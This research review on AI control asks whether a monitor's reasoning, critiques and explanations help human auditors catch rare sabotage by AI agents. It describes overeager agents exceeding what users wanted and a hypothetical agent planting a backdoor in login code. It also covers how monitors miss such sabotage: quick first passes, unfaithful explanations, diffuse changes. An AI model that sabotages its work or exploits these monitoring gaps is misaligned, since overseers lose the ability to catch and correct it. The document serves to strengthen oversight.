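Sabotage in code can be hard to recognise without working through what the code does, and the evidence for reasoning is strongest on this kind of task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, had the same judges pick the better of two responses with reasoning switched on and off, so the reasoning judges were not simply better models. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with questions of safety or knowledge, and sometimes hurt, for instance by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

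*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) likewise found that models trained to reason were much better at identifying correct code than earlier models, even those prompted to reason. Other improvements in the newer models may explain part of the gap, so this is weaker evidence than the on/off comparison. The benefit also extends beyond code. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning judges scored 84.45 on a multilingual test, compared with 75.57 for non-reasoning judges.

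More capable judges may need written reasoning less. Zhang and colleagues found less room for improvement in larger models, but their largest had only 8 billion parameters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that on hard questions, weaker judges became much less consistent when they answered without explanations, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. A trusted monitor is usually a weaker model, so it may gain more from reasoning than an untrusted one would.

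These results don't contradict the ones on ranking, because they measure different things. Choosing the better of two responses tests whether the verdict is correct, and half the responses are the worse one. The operator's monitor has to keep ten sabotaged actions from being outranked by too many of the 9,990 harmless ones. To catch the login edit, the monitor has to work out that line 212 accepts tokens that never expire, and its scores for thousands of other edits have to reflect enough uncertainty to rank them sensibly. None of these experiments measured recall on rare sabotage by AI agents, so they don't directly show whether reasoning would help the operator's monitor.

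### Scoring 10,000 mostly harmless actions

One compromise is to use reasoning on only some actions, as Anthropic does in the automated check in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that first gives a one-token yes/no verdict on whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The model looks at the action again only if the verdict is "yes", and this time it reasons before deciding.

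On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases, and those cases involved overeager agents rather than deliberate sabotage.

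Claude Code needs a yes/no verdict because it has to either block an action or let it run, but an operator choosing which actions to audit doesn't need one. At Anthropic's rates, the first stage would flag about 850 of the operator's harmless actions, far too many for 100 audits. The second stage would clear all but about 40 of them, leaving about 60 audits unused. If the second stage reordered the flagged actions instead of clearing them, the auditors could use those 60 audits on actions it would otherwise have wrongly cleared.

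Averaging the direct score with the reasoned one may work better than using either alone. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on six sets of chatbot answers, and the average generally matched or beat the better of the two scores. On questions about Covid-19, where reasoning helped, direct scoring caught 26.6% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit, reasoning caught 70.6%, and the average caught 79.2%.

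A quick first pass can miss sabotage that looks ordinary until somebody works through it. If the direct score ranks the login edit 3,000th, the monitor never reasons about it, although reasoning helps most with this kind of action. Zhang and colleagues propose training a separate program to send a case for reasoning when the likely gain in accuracy is large enough to justify the extra reasoning. The operator could also use a simpler rule based on the type of action, having the monitor reason about every change to security code, whatever its first score, and skip routine file reads.

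Even direct token probabilities may leave out some of what a model has detected. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe, a small program, to predict errors from a judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes to reach its verdict. The judges checked solutions to mathematics problems, and reviewers could look at only 5% of the solutions. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, ranking by the probability of "yes" caught 26.3% of the wrong answers to school-level problems, while the probe caught 48.7%. The probe did better in all six combinations of model and dataset, though in one case by only 1.3 percentage points.

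A probe must be trained on labelled examples, and an operator that confirms about four acts of sabotage a day would collect them slowly. The probe may also stop working when conditions change. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, with some technical settings also changed, it ranked answers worse than the judge's own token probabilities did in five of six tests.

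## Can a monitor put into words what its score picks up?

A monitor might score the login edit 87 out of 100 but, when an auditor asks what is wrong with it, offer only a vague remark about unusual code. Similarly, most people can tell a photo of a cat from a photo of a dog at a glance, but few could explain how. A model acts as a discriminator when it sorts good work from bad, usually by scoring it, and writes a critique when it states what is wrong with the work. Researchers call the difference between how well it does these two things the discriminator-critique gap.

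If the gap is positive, the scores are better than the critiques, and explained flags leave out some of what the monitor has detected. If it is negative, the critiques catch problems that the scores miss, and an operator that ranks actions by score alone wastes part of its monitor's ability. Published experiments have found both positive and negative gaps.

### How researchers first measured the gap

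A score is hard to compare directly with a paragraph of criticism, so Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used each to choose between answers to the same question. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story took place in a video game. They trained the same model to write, score and criticise summaries, so whatever it had learned for one job should have been available for the others.

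The measurement went as follows:

1. The model writes *N* answers to a question. In the main results, *N* was 2.
2. The model scores each answer by the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer has a flaw. The researchers pick the answer with the lowest score.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers pick the answer that comes off best.
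4. People rate the quality of both picks.

gap = quality of answers picked by score − quality of answers picked by critique

One measure of quality is how often the picked answer beats a random answer from the same model. Picking at random wins 50% of the time, and always picking the better of two answers wins only 75%. If picking by score won 62% of the time and picking by critique won 57%, the gap would be five percentage points.

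Saunders and colleagues also used artificial tasks, in which a program could check every answer and every critique.

| Task | What a critique had to name | Which picked better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw | Score |
| Finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula | A part of the formula that the values fail | Score |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
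| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Critique |
| Answering reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |

The critiques probably did better than the scores on the last three tasks because a program that knew the right answers threw out false critiques, while the scores had no such check. If the model answered 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, its critique might claim that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The model could guess at this without penalty, because the program would discard a wrong guess. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the scores would have done better if the model had also had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this on these tasks.

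Human auditors also check a monitor's claims, so an operator could benefit from the same effect. The benefit depends on how long the checking takes, which could range from a moment to confirm one digit to an entire 24-minute audit spent on a false claim about line 212.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their scores also improved, and there was no clear trend of critiques catching up. As models grew, the gap stayed about the same on summaries, may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, and may have widened on reading comprehension. Critiques worked better when people saw eight for each summary instead of one, though picking by score still seemed slightly more effective.

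These results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in a current monitor, because the models dated from 2022 and had learned to criticise only by imitating human examples. A caution from Saunders and colleagues about interpreting a gap is still relevant. A model might recognise from the style which worker wrote a summary, and might have learned that this worker makes more mistakes. Its score would then be informative, but not based on any particular flaw that a critique could name. A monitor might likewise give high scores to code that merely resembles the sabotage in its training examples.

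Newer models can also detect an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, describes planting mistakes in the written working of reasoning models. The models still reached the right answer without acknowledging the mistake. Their internal activations differed between these cases and ordinary ones, and the researchers could control error detection by adjusting the pattern involved. However, the models were solving problems rather than reviewing someone else's work, and their silence doesn't show that they would have failed to describe the mistake if asked.

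### Critiques that find what the score misses

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. They then trained discriminators to predict whether somebody had tampered with a program, and critics to comment on specific lines.

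The discriminators' scores poorly predicted how well the critics would do. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a model to give scores does not draw out everything it has learned. If a monitor behaved the same way, its critiques would correctly describe about half of the sabotage that it most confidently scored as harmless.

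The 54% figure probably overstates how well the critics do, since any method tends to look good on cases chosen because another method failed on them. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often discriminators recognised tampering that the critics missed. The discriminators and critics were also separate models with different training, so the comparison does not show what a single model can and can't put into words.

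A critic can also catch many bugs by making many claims. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include imaginary ones. The version they used for most of their comparisons commented on four passages per program on average. At that rate, a monitor reviewing 10,000 actions a day would make 40,000 claims, nearly all of them about harmless work. The operator would still need a way to rank the claims. McAleese and colleagues used a model to predict how highly people would rate each critique. Starting with the critiques that had the highest predicted ratings raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the share of imaginary ones.

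Saunders and colleagues give a reason to expect critiques to do better on unfamiliar flaws. Suppose no human expert knows about a common type of security hole. People would label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole, and an expert who read the description could confirm it. The same could be true of a new kind of sabotage. But sabotage spread over many small changes may be hard to describe at all. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs can also be spread out and hard to describe, and that they did not study such bugs.

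The direction of the gap may also depend on what developers train a model to do. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a method that trains a model first to detect errors and then to give useful criticism. In one example, the model could detect an error after the first stage, but it didn't also give advice that led to a correct answer until after the second.

### Critical findings with mild scores

A model's written findings can contradict its scores, even in the same report. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 23 research packages, each containing a project's claims, code, results and a log of what the researchers had tried. The researchers running the test planted five faults in every package. One was a claim that recommended an approach the project's log listed as a dead end.

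The AI auditor caught this contradiction in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. But it scored those 22 packages 3 or 4 out of 5 on the relevant quality, when its scoring guide required a 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues recommend calculating scores from the list of findings instead of letting the model give them separately.

Ranking actions by the severity of the written finding would help when a monitor lists line 212 as a critical security hole in its report but gives a score of only 40. The login edit would then move near the top of the list. However, the AI auditor had only four grades of severity, so the ranking would contain many ties, and the operator would need the original scores to break them. Every package in the test also contained planted faults, so the results do not show how often the AI auditor would report a critical fault in sound work. If a monitor did so for 1% of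 harmless actions, those false findings alone would use up the day's 100 audits.

Findings can also miss problems. The AI auditor caught only 5 of 23 planted experiments that were listed as supporting a nonexistent claim. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the auditor working through the claims one at a time and looking at an experiment only when a claim led to it. A score calculated from the findings would also have missed the other 18.

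A monitor can therefore give a flaw a high score without writing a correct critique of it, or write a correct critique without giving a high score. An operator would have to measure how often each happens with its own monitor, for example by planting known flaws in ordinary agent work and counting both kinds of case.

### Does an explanation give the real reasons?

A monitor may identify a real fault in an action but have given the action a high score for some other reason. Its explanation is then plausible but not faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) also draws this distinction for models that explain human choices. Reading the explanation more carefully does not show whether it is faithful, because a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one can use the same words.

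Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a cue that should not affect the score and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the same login edit scores 87 when the record lists an AI agent as the author and 30 when it lists a senior engineer. The listed author must account for the difference. If both explanations cover only line 212, they leave out what changed the score.

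*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) defines two measures for this kind of test. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter swaps the cues, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the cue. A high shift rate with a low acknowledgment rate means that the written reasons often omit a cue that affects the verdicts.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports this pattern in models judging which of two responses was better. The judges consistently preferred a response labelled as from 2025 over one labelled as from 1950. They also preferred responses labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, and both to those of unknown origin. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

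*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) extended the test to changes in the explanations themselves. Five small judge models compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same model had paraphrased both summaries, so there was no good reason to prefer either one. The judges saw each pair first without labels, then with labels that credited one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. Other runs swapped the labels or replaced them with an uninformative badge.

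The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts as different as possible, the average distance between explanations with and without labels was about 0.75 to 0.81. That seems very high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. A changed explanation is also not necessarily false, since several explanations of a summary may be true. The explanations that leaned toward whatever the label suggested are more telling. They made up about 43% of explanations for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than about 10% for the other three judges.

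In another experiment, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the correct labels. They changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Working through a list of criteria first made almost no difference. But when the judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes without editing the notes, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

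Part of that stability may come from ties. Judges using the locked notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which leaves fewer preferences for a label to overturn. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because judges using only the list of criteria called 71% to 84% of pairs a tie and still changed most of their verdicts. Swapped labels alone barely moved the ordinary judges toward the summary the labels favoured, so these judges may have been reacting to the correction rather than to the labels. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

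An operator could copy the locked notes by having its monitor collect evidence pointers first and then score the action from those pointers alone. The explanation would then be more likely to contain the real reasons for the score, but the score would lose anything the monitor had detected and could not quote. Passing a cue test would not prove that the explanations were faithful, because the test covers only the cues that somebody thought to change. For example, a monitor that ignores the author's name might still change its score based on the file name.

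### Unfaithful explanations can still reveal errors

An explanation can help an operator spot a wrong verdict even if it does not describe how the model reached it. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers did in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as pressing a student for reasons. The models also wrote a short explanation for each label. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the explanation's words alone whether the label was correct.

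The program was right on 81% of 6,110 explanations it had not seen before. Based on the study's figures, always making the more common guess would have been right about 54% of the time. Explanations of wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and were usually longer. Ahtisham and colleagues do not assume that the explanations are faithful. The method needs only a reliable difference in wording between explanations of right and wrong verdicts.

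That difference may not always reflect the model's uncertainty. Ahtisham and colleagues give an example of hedging in which the model wrote that a teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The "might" is part of the student's question and doesn't express doubt about the label. The program also had more trouble detecting some models' mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, but only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that as models write more fluently, their explanations of wrong labels will look more like their explanations of correct ones.

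The models had instructions to explain a label only when they found one of the teaching techniques, so the program learned to recognise false positives. In monitoring, this would help an operator decide which flags are false alarms, but it would not help find sabotage that got a low score and no explanation. Like a probe, such a program needs labelled examples. Ahtisham and colleagues used about 24,000, which would take the hypothetical operator's five auditors about eight months to produce.

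### What happens if a score needs a reason?

Suppose the operator has auditors open a high-scoring action only if the monitor can name a specific fault in it. Six of the day's 100 highest-scoring actions are sabotaged. The monitor names a fault in four of these and in 30 of the 94 harmless ones, so the auditors now open 34 actions instead of 100. About one in eight of those is sabotaged, up from one in 17, so the rule looks like an improvement.

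But the rule has removed two sabotaged actions that the score had correctly put on the list. If the login edit is one of them, no auditor reads line 212. The operator can use the 66 spare audits on actions further down the ranking, but only four of the other 9,900 actions are sabotaged, and the auditors would have to audit two of those four to make up for the two removed.

The loss in catches may be smaller, because auditors may often fail to recognise sabotage that the monitor can't describe. If they recognised it 30% of the time instead of 70%, the operator would lose 0.6 catches a day from the two missing actions rather than 1.4. The operator could avoid this loss by having auditors open the 34 actions with a stated fault first and then the other 66, as long as they had time for all 100.

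## Do explanations help human auditors catch more?

An explanation can help an auditor recognise sabotage in an action she is reviewing, or help her finish sooner and review more actions. It can also slow her down or lead her to the wrong verdict. Card-fraud analysts, who review purchases that software has scored for risk, are the closest match to an operator's auditors. In two experiments, the same three analysts received the same kinds of explanation, but the results conflicted.

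### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Both experiments used the records of a large online retailer whose software gives every purchase a fraud score. The software approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones. Analysts decide the rest, using details such as the delivery address, the customer's device and the card's history.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the three professional analysts review past purchases in stages. At first they saw only the data on each purchase, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features, or items of data, that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. Three widely used programs (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) produced the lists.

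| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and explanation (range for the three programs) | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 s |

Half of the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were most accurate with no help from the software. With the score, they did barely better than guessing. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Most of the apparent gain came from rejecting fewer honest purchases, not from catching more fraud.

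In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then redesigned the experiment to be more like the analysts' ordinary work. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, the actual rate among those that analysts review. The analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs. Each condition covered 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.

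The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the software's data. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Honest purchases rejected | Decisions the analysts were sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 18.7% | 12% |
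| Data and score | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 24% |
| With SHAP list | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter list | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 33% |
| With LIME list | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 36% |
| With random features | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | Similar to score alone |
| With irrelevant facts | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | Similar to score alone |

This time the score helped. The analysts caught as much fraud as before, rejected fewer honest purchases and saved 28 seconds per decision. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts settling more cases themselves. The share of purchases they sent to a senior colleague fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and each of those added ten minutes to the recorded time.

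Explanations saved 6 to 16 of those seconds but did not improve the decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated how much revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as much costlier than a lost sale. The loss was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three real kinds of explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

The share of fraud caught fell by about ten percentage points when the analysts had explanations. This could also be chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is about eight frauds. If explanations lowered recognition by the same proportion among the hypothetical operator's auditors, expected catches would fall by a fifth.

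The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and up to 36% with an explanation, though they passed on about as many purchases either way. They rated the placebos as poor information, but their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real lists. An operator therefore can't find out whether explanations work by asking its auditors to rate them.

### Why the two fraud studies disagree

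In both studies, analysts were slowest with only the data and much faster with the score. With explanations, their speed was usually in between. The studies disagree about accuracy, probably mainly because their samples contained different shares of fraud.

Analysts who usually see 15% fraud approve most purchases. In the first study, they approved about 77% of purchases when they had the score, although only half were legitimate. That habit would have produced far fewer errors at the usual fraud rate. The samples were also small enough that some of the 11-point fall in accuracy could be due to chance.

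Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. In the second study, an analyst who approved everything would have caught no fraud but been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Similarly, an auditor who cleared all 100 of the operator's highest-scoring actions would be 94% accurate and miss six acts of sabotage.

The order of the conditions limits what either study can show. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each condition to a separate group, so everyone saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice could explain some of the time the score seemed to save. It can't easily explain why the analysts slowed down when they got explanations, since they had had even more practice by then. In the second study, the placebo explanations came last, and the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists by then, which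 makes the comparison between real and placebo explanations less reliable.

A list of features is also very different from an explanation written by a language model. The list shows which data moved the score and in which direction, but not why those data suggest fraud, and everything in it was already on the analyst's screen. A language model that flagged the login edit could explain how line 212 relates to the task and what an attacker could do with that line. The fraud studies are therefore stronger evidence against showing auditors a score breakdown than against showing them an argument about the code.

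The analysts' comments suggest why the lists took time without helping. One analyst checked the listed features against the data. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. They wanted explanations they could easily verify and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also said they normally get feedback on their mistakes. The experiment did not provide any, so they had little chance to learn when to trust a list.

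Explanations don't always slow reviewers down. In a test of *XGuardian* (2026), software that detects cheating in shooting games and explains its findings, reviewers took longer on cases they were unsure about only when they had no explanations. But the test had only four reviewers and six cases, so it is very weak evidence.

### Quotations help more than verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the parts of an explanation separately. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. They also trained an AI fact-checker to do the same job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was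 the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

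They then compared ten groups of people. One had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individuals in three of these groups were right about the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures.

| Help | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
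| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

One caption in the paper gives 69.3% as the accuracy of people with no help, but 67.3% fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. Of the forms of help, only quotations raised overall accuracy by more than chance could explain. Search results without selected quotations left it almost unchanged, at 68.7%.

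People who were also shown the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right, but much worse than they would have done alone when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit, even though participants had read several warnings that the output could be misleading. In a separate test, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, even with double pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right.

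Over-reliance was clear when people saw a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. This matters for explained flags because a high suspicion score followed by an argument that the action is sabotage closely resembles a verdict with reasoning.

Quotations seem safer because people have to draw their own conclusions from them. Jain and colleagues also point out that the fact-checker could find good evidence but reach a wrong verdict, in which case the quotations would still help. A monitor that misreads the login edit may likewise point to the right line.

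### What over-reliance would do to an audit queue

Of the 100 actions in the operator's daily audit queue, 94 are harmless, so a monitor that argues that every action is sabotage is right about only six. Applying Jain and colleagues' figures to these actions gives a rough idea of what effect each kind of help might have.

| Help | Sabotaged actions recognised (of 6) | Harmless actions wrongly called sabotage (of 94) |
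|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 36 |
| Evidence only | 4.8 | 34 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 5.2 | 52 |

The error rates come from ordinary people judging difficult sentences, so real auditors would surely accuse fewer harmless actions. The pattern is more informative than the exact rates. If auditors tend to follow the monitor, its arguments help them recognise real sabotage but also lead them to make more false accusations. An operator that can easily investigate an accusation might accept that, but one that shuts down an agent after every accusation probably would not.

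This calculation assumes that the monitor suspects a sabotaged action for the right reasons. But a monitor might give the login edit a high score because of a harmless change on line 30 and never mention line 212. An auditor who checked line 30 and found nothing wrong might then clear the whole action.

### The benefit can disappear with practice

Quotations no longer made a clear difference when Jain and colleagues ran another round of the experiment, in which many participants had already done similar work. People with no help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing people the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

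The researchers had also combined the fact-checker's verdicts on the easier sentences with a majority vote on the uncertain ones by people who saw quotations. This reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the voters had no help. But they let earlier participants join that experiment, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Auditors who review agents' code every day would have far more practice than these participants. They might soon learn to find the suspicious line themselves, and a pointer to it would then add little. But checking facts online is a fairly uniform task, while an agent might write code in a language or for a system that an experienced auditor has never seen. Pointers could still help with unfamiliar code long after they had stopped helping with familiar code.

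Every form of help also made people slower. Search results alone added the most time, possibly because people read them carefully, and quotations also added a good deal. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy per sentence, which is the right measure when somebody has to check every sentence anyway. An operator with a fixed number of auditors' hours would also need to know how much the extra time would reduce the number of audits they could complete.

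### Arguments for and against

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to give people arguments on more than one side. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on reports of illegal social media posts in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. A user who reports a post under European Union law has to explain why it is illegal, which is difficult without legal training. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to read a simulated feed, report the illegal posts and choose the provision of German law that each one broke.

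The participants were in three equal groups. One had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Each participant with AI help saw one illegal post on which the AI was right and one on which it favoured the wrong provision.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
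|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

If both differences in accuracy are real, arguments for and against give better results overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. Explanations in an audit queue would be wrong far more often than that, because most of them argue that a harmless action is sabotage. The 4.7-point disadvantage of arguments for and against when the AI was right could be due to chance, which would make the case for them stronger.

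Plausible mistakes misled people most. When the AI suggested a provision close to the correct one, people who saw a single suggestion often accepted it. Arguments for and against helped most in these cases and less with irrelevant suggestions, which people noticed more easily. A monitor's false alarms are likely to include many plausible ones. The login edit would be one if line 212 turned out to support an old phone app, because the argument that it was a back door would still sound convincing.

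Sekwenz and colleagues showed the third group counterarguments but no highlighted suggestion, and either change could explain the better results. When the AI was wrong, the wrong provision had the strongest supporting arguments, and some of the alternatives had little more than placeholder text. People still resisted the error, which suggests that the missing suggestion may have mattered a great deal.

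One of Jain and colleagues' conditions supports that interpretation. They showed people two complete outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. People did not over-rely on either, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. This condition contained twice as much text as the next longest, and participants may have ignored the text. The fact-checker also had not been trained to argue both sides.

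Participants' choices improved, but their written explanations of why each post was illegal did not clearly improve. Two trained raters scored the explanations and found no clear gain from either form of AI help over no help. This could matter to an operator whose auditors have to justify an accusation to somebody else.

### Earlier successes with AI critics

Two older OpenAI studies are more favourable to explanations. Both used models much weaker than today's, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current monitors, but how people used the help is still informative.

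In the main experiment of Saunders et al. (2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of long texts. Those who saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though people also found more of the serious ones.

A reader who accepts every critique will also appear to find more flaws. To check for this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each one. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without them, so the critiques had not made people noticeably less careful.

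Critiques helped people find more flaws in about the same amount of time. In an earlier version of the experiment, people without critiques spent 6.27 minutes on each summary and found 0.74 flaws on average. With eight critiques, they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31 flaws. With four, they found 1.06 flaws and may have worked slightly faster, at 5.82 minutes.

However, the task was well suited to showing a benefit. People were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so a critique could alert them to something in a passage they had skipped. They were also told to find as many flaws as they could, so any help in finding more counted as a benefit. People found fault with 78% of the model's summaries with help and 54% without it. An auditor whose queue is 94% harmless needs to identify the harmful items rather than find fault with more items.

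When Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two answers rather than list flaws, the model's critiques improved accuracy too little to distinguish from noise. Critiques written by humans did help, so there was room for accuracy to improve. This task is closer to an auditor's job, since she has to reach a verdict on the whole action.

The researchers also tried adding evidence pointers. Clicking a critique highlighted supporting quotations, and a button took the reader to the right place in the text. People found no more flaws than with the critiques alone, but they saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. This highlighting requires no judgement from the model, and a monitor could add it to any explanation that mentions specific lines.

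McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code in 2024. Their critic, CriticGPT, commented on specific passages of Python programs, and experienced contractors could keep, edit, delete or add to its comments. Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's own, but included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked alone reported even fewer false problems.

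These contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. That suits an operator that wants auditors to throw out false alarms, but it suggests auditors may not look far beyond what the monitor mentions. Contractors working alone may have missed bugs for reasons that would also apply to auditors. McAleese and colleagues suggest that these contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

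Every program in this comparison contained a bug that somebody had already found. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, this time having it write one critique per answer instead of choosing the best of several. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique found a serious one 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques found serious problems in 6% of answers rated flawless. The critic had selected the answers for the reviewers who saw critiques, so the higher rate reflects that selection as well as its explanations. The result still suggests that a critic can draw attention to problems that a first human review has missed.

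AI can also help people by suggesting tests to run instead of giving them arguments to assess. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for inputs that would make an AI system fail. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when another AI suggested test scenarios. Testers could check a suggestion by running it, so a bad one wasted an attempt but was unlikely to mislead them about whether the system had failed. A monitor could similarly suggest an input that would show whether line 212 lets an intruder log in.

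### When do explanations help?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in whether readers could check the help against something, whether it gave them information they lacked, and whether it took them extra time.

| Help | Can the reader check it? | Does it add something the reader lacks? | Effect on decisions | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | The data, but not their importance | Very little | No clear gain | Slower |
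| Quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, until readers gain practice | Better at first, then no clear gain | Slower |
| Reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, but it may be wrong | Better if the AI is right, worse if wrong | Slower |
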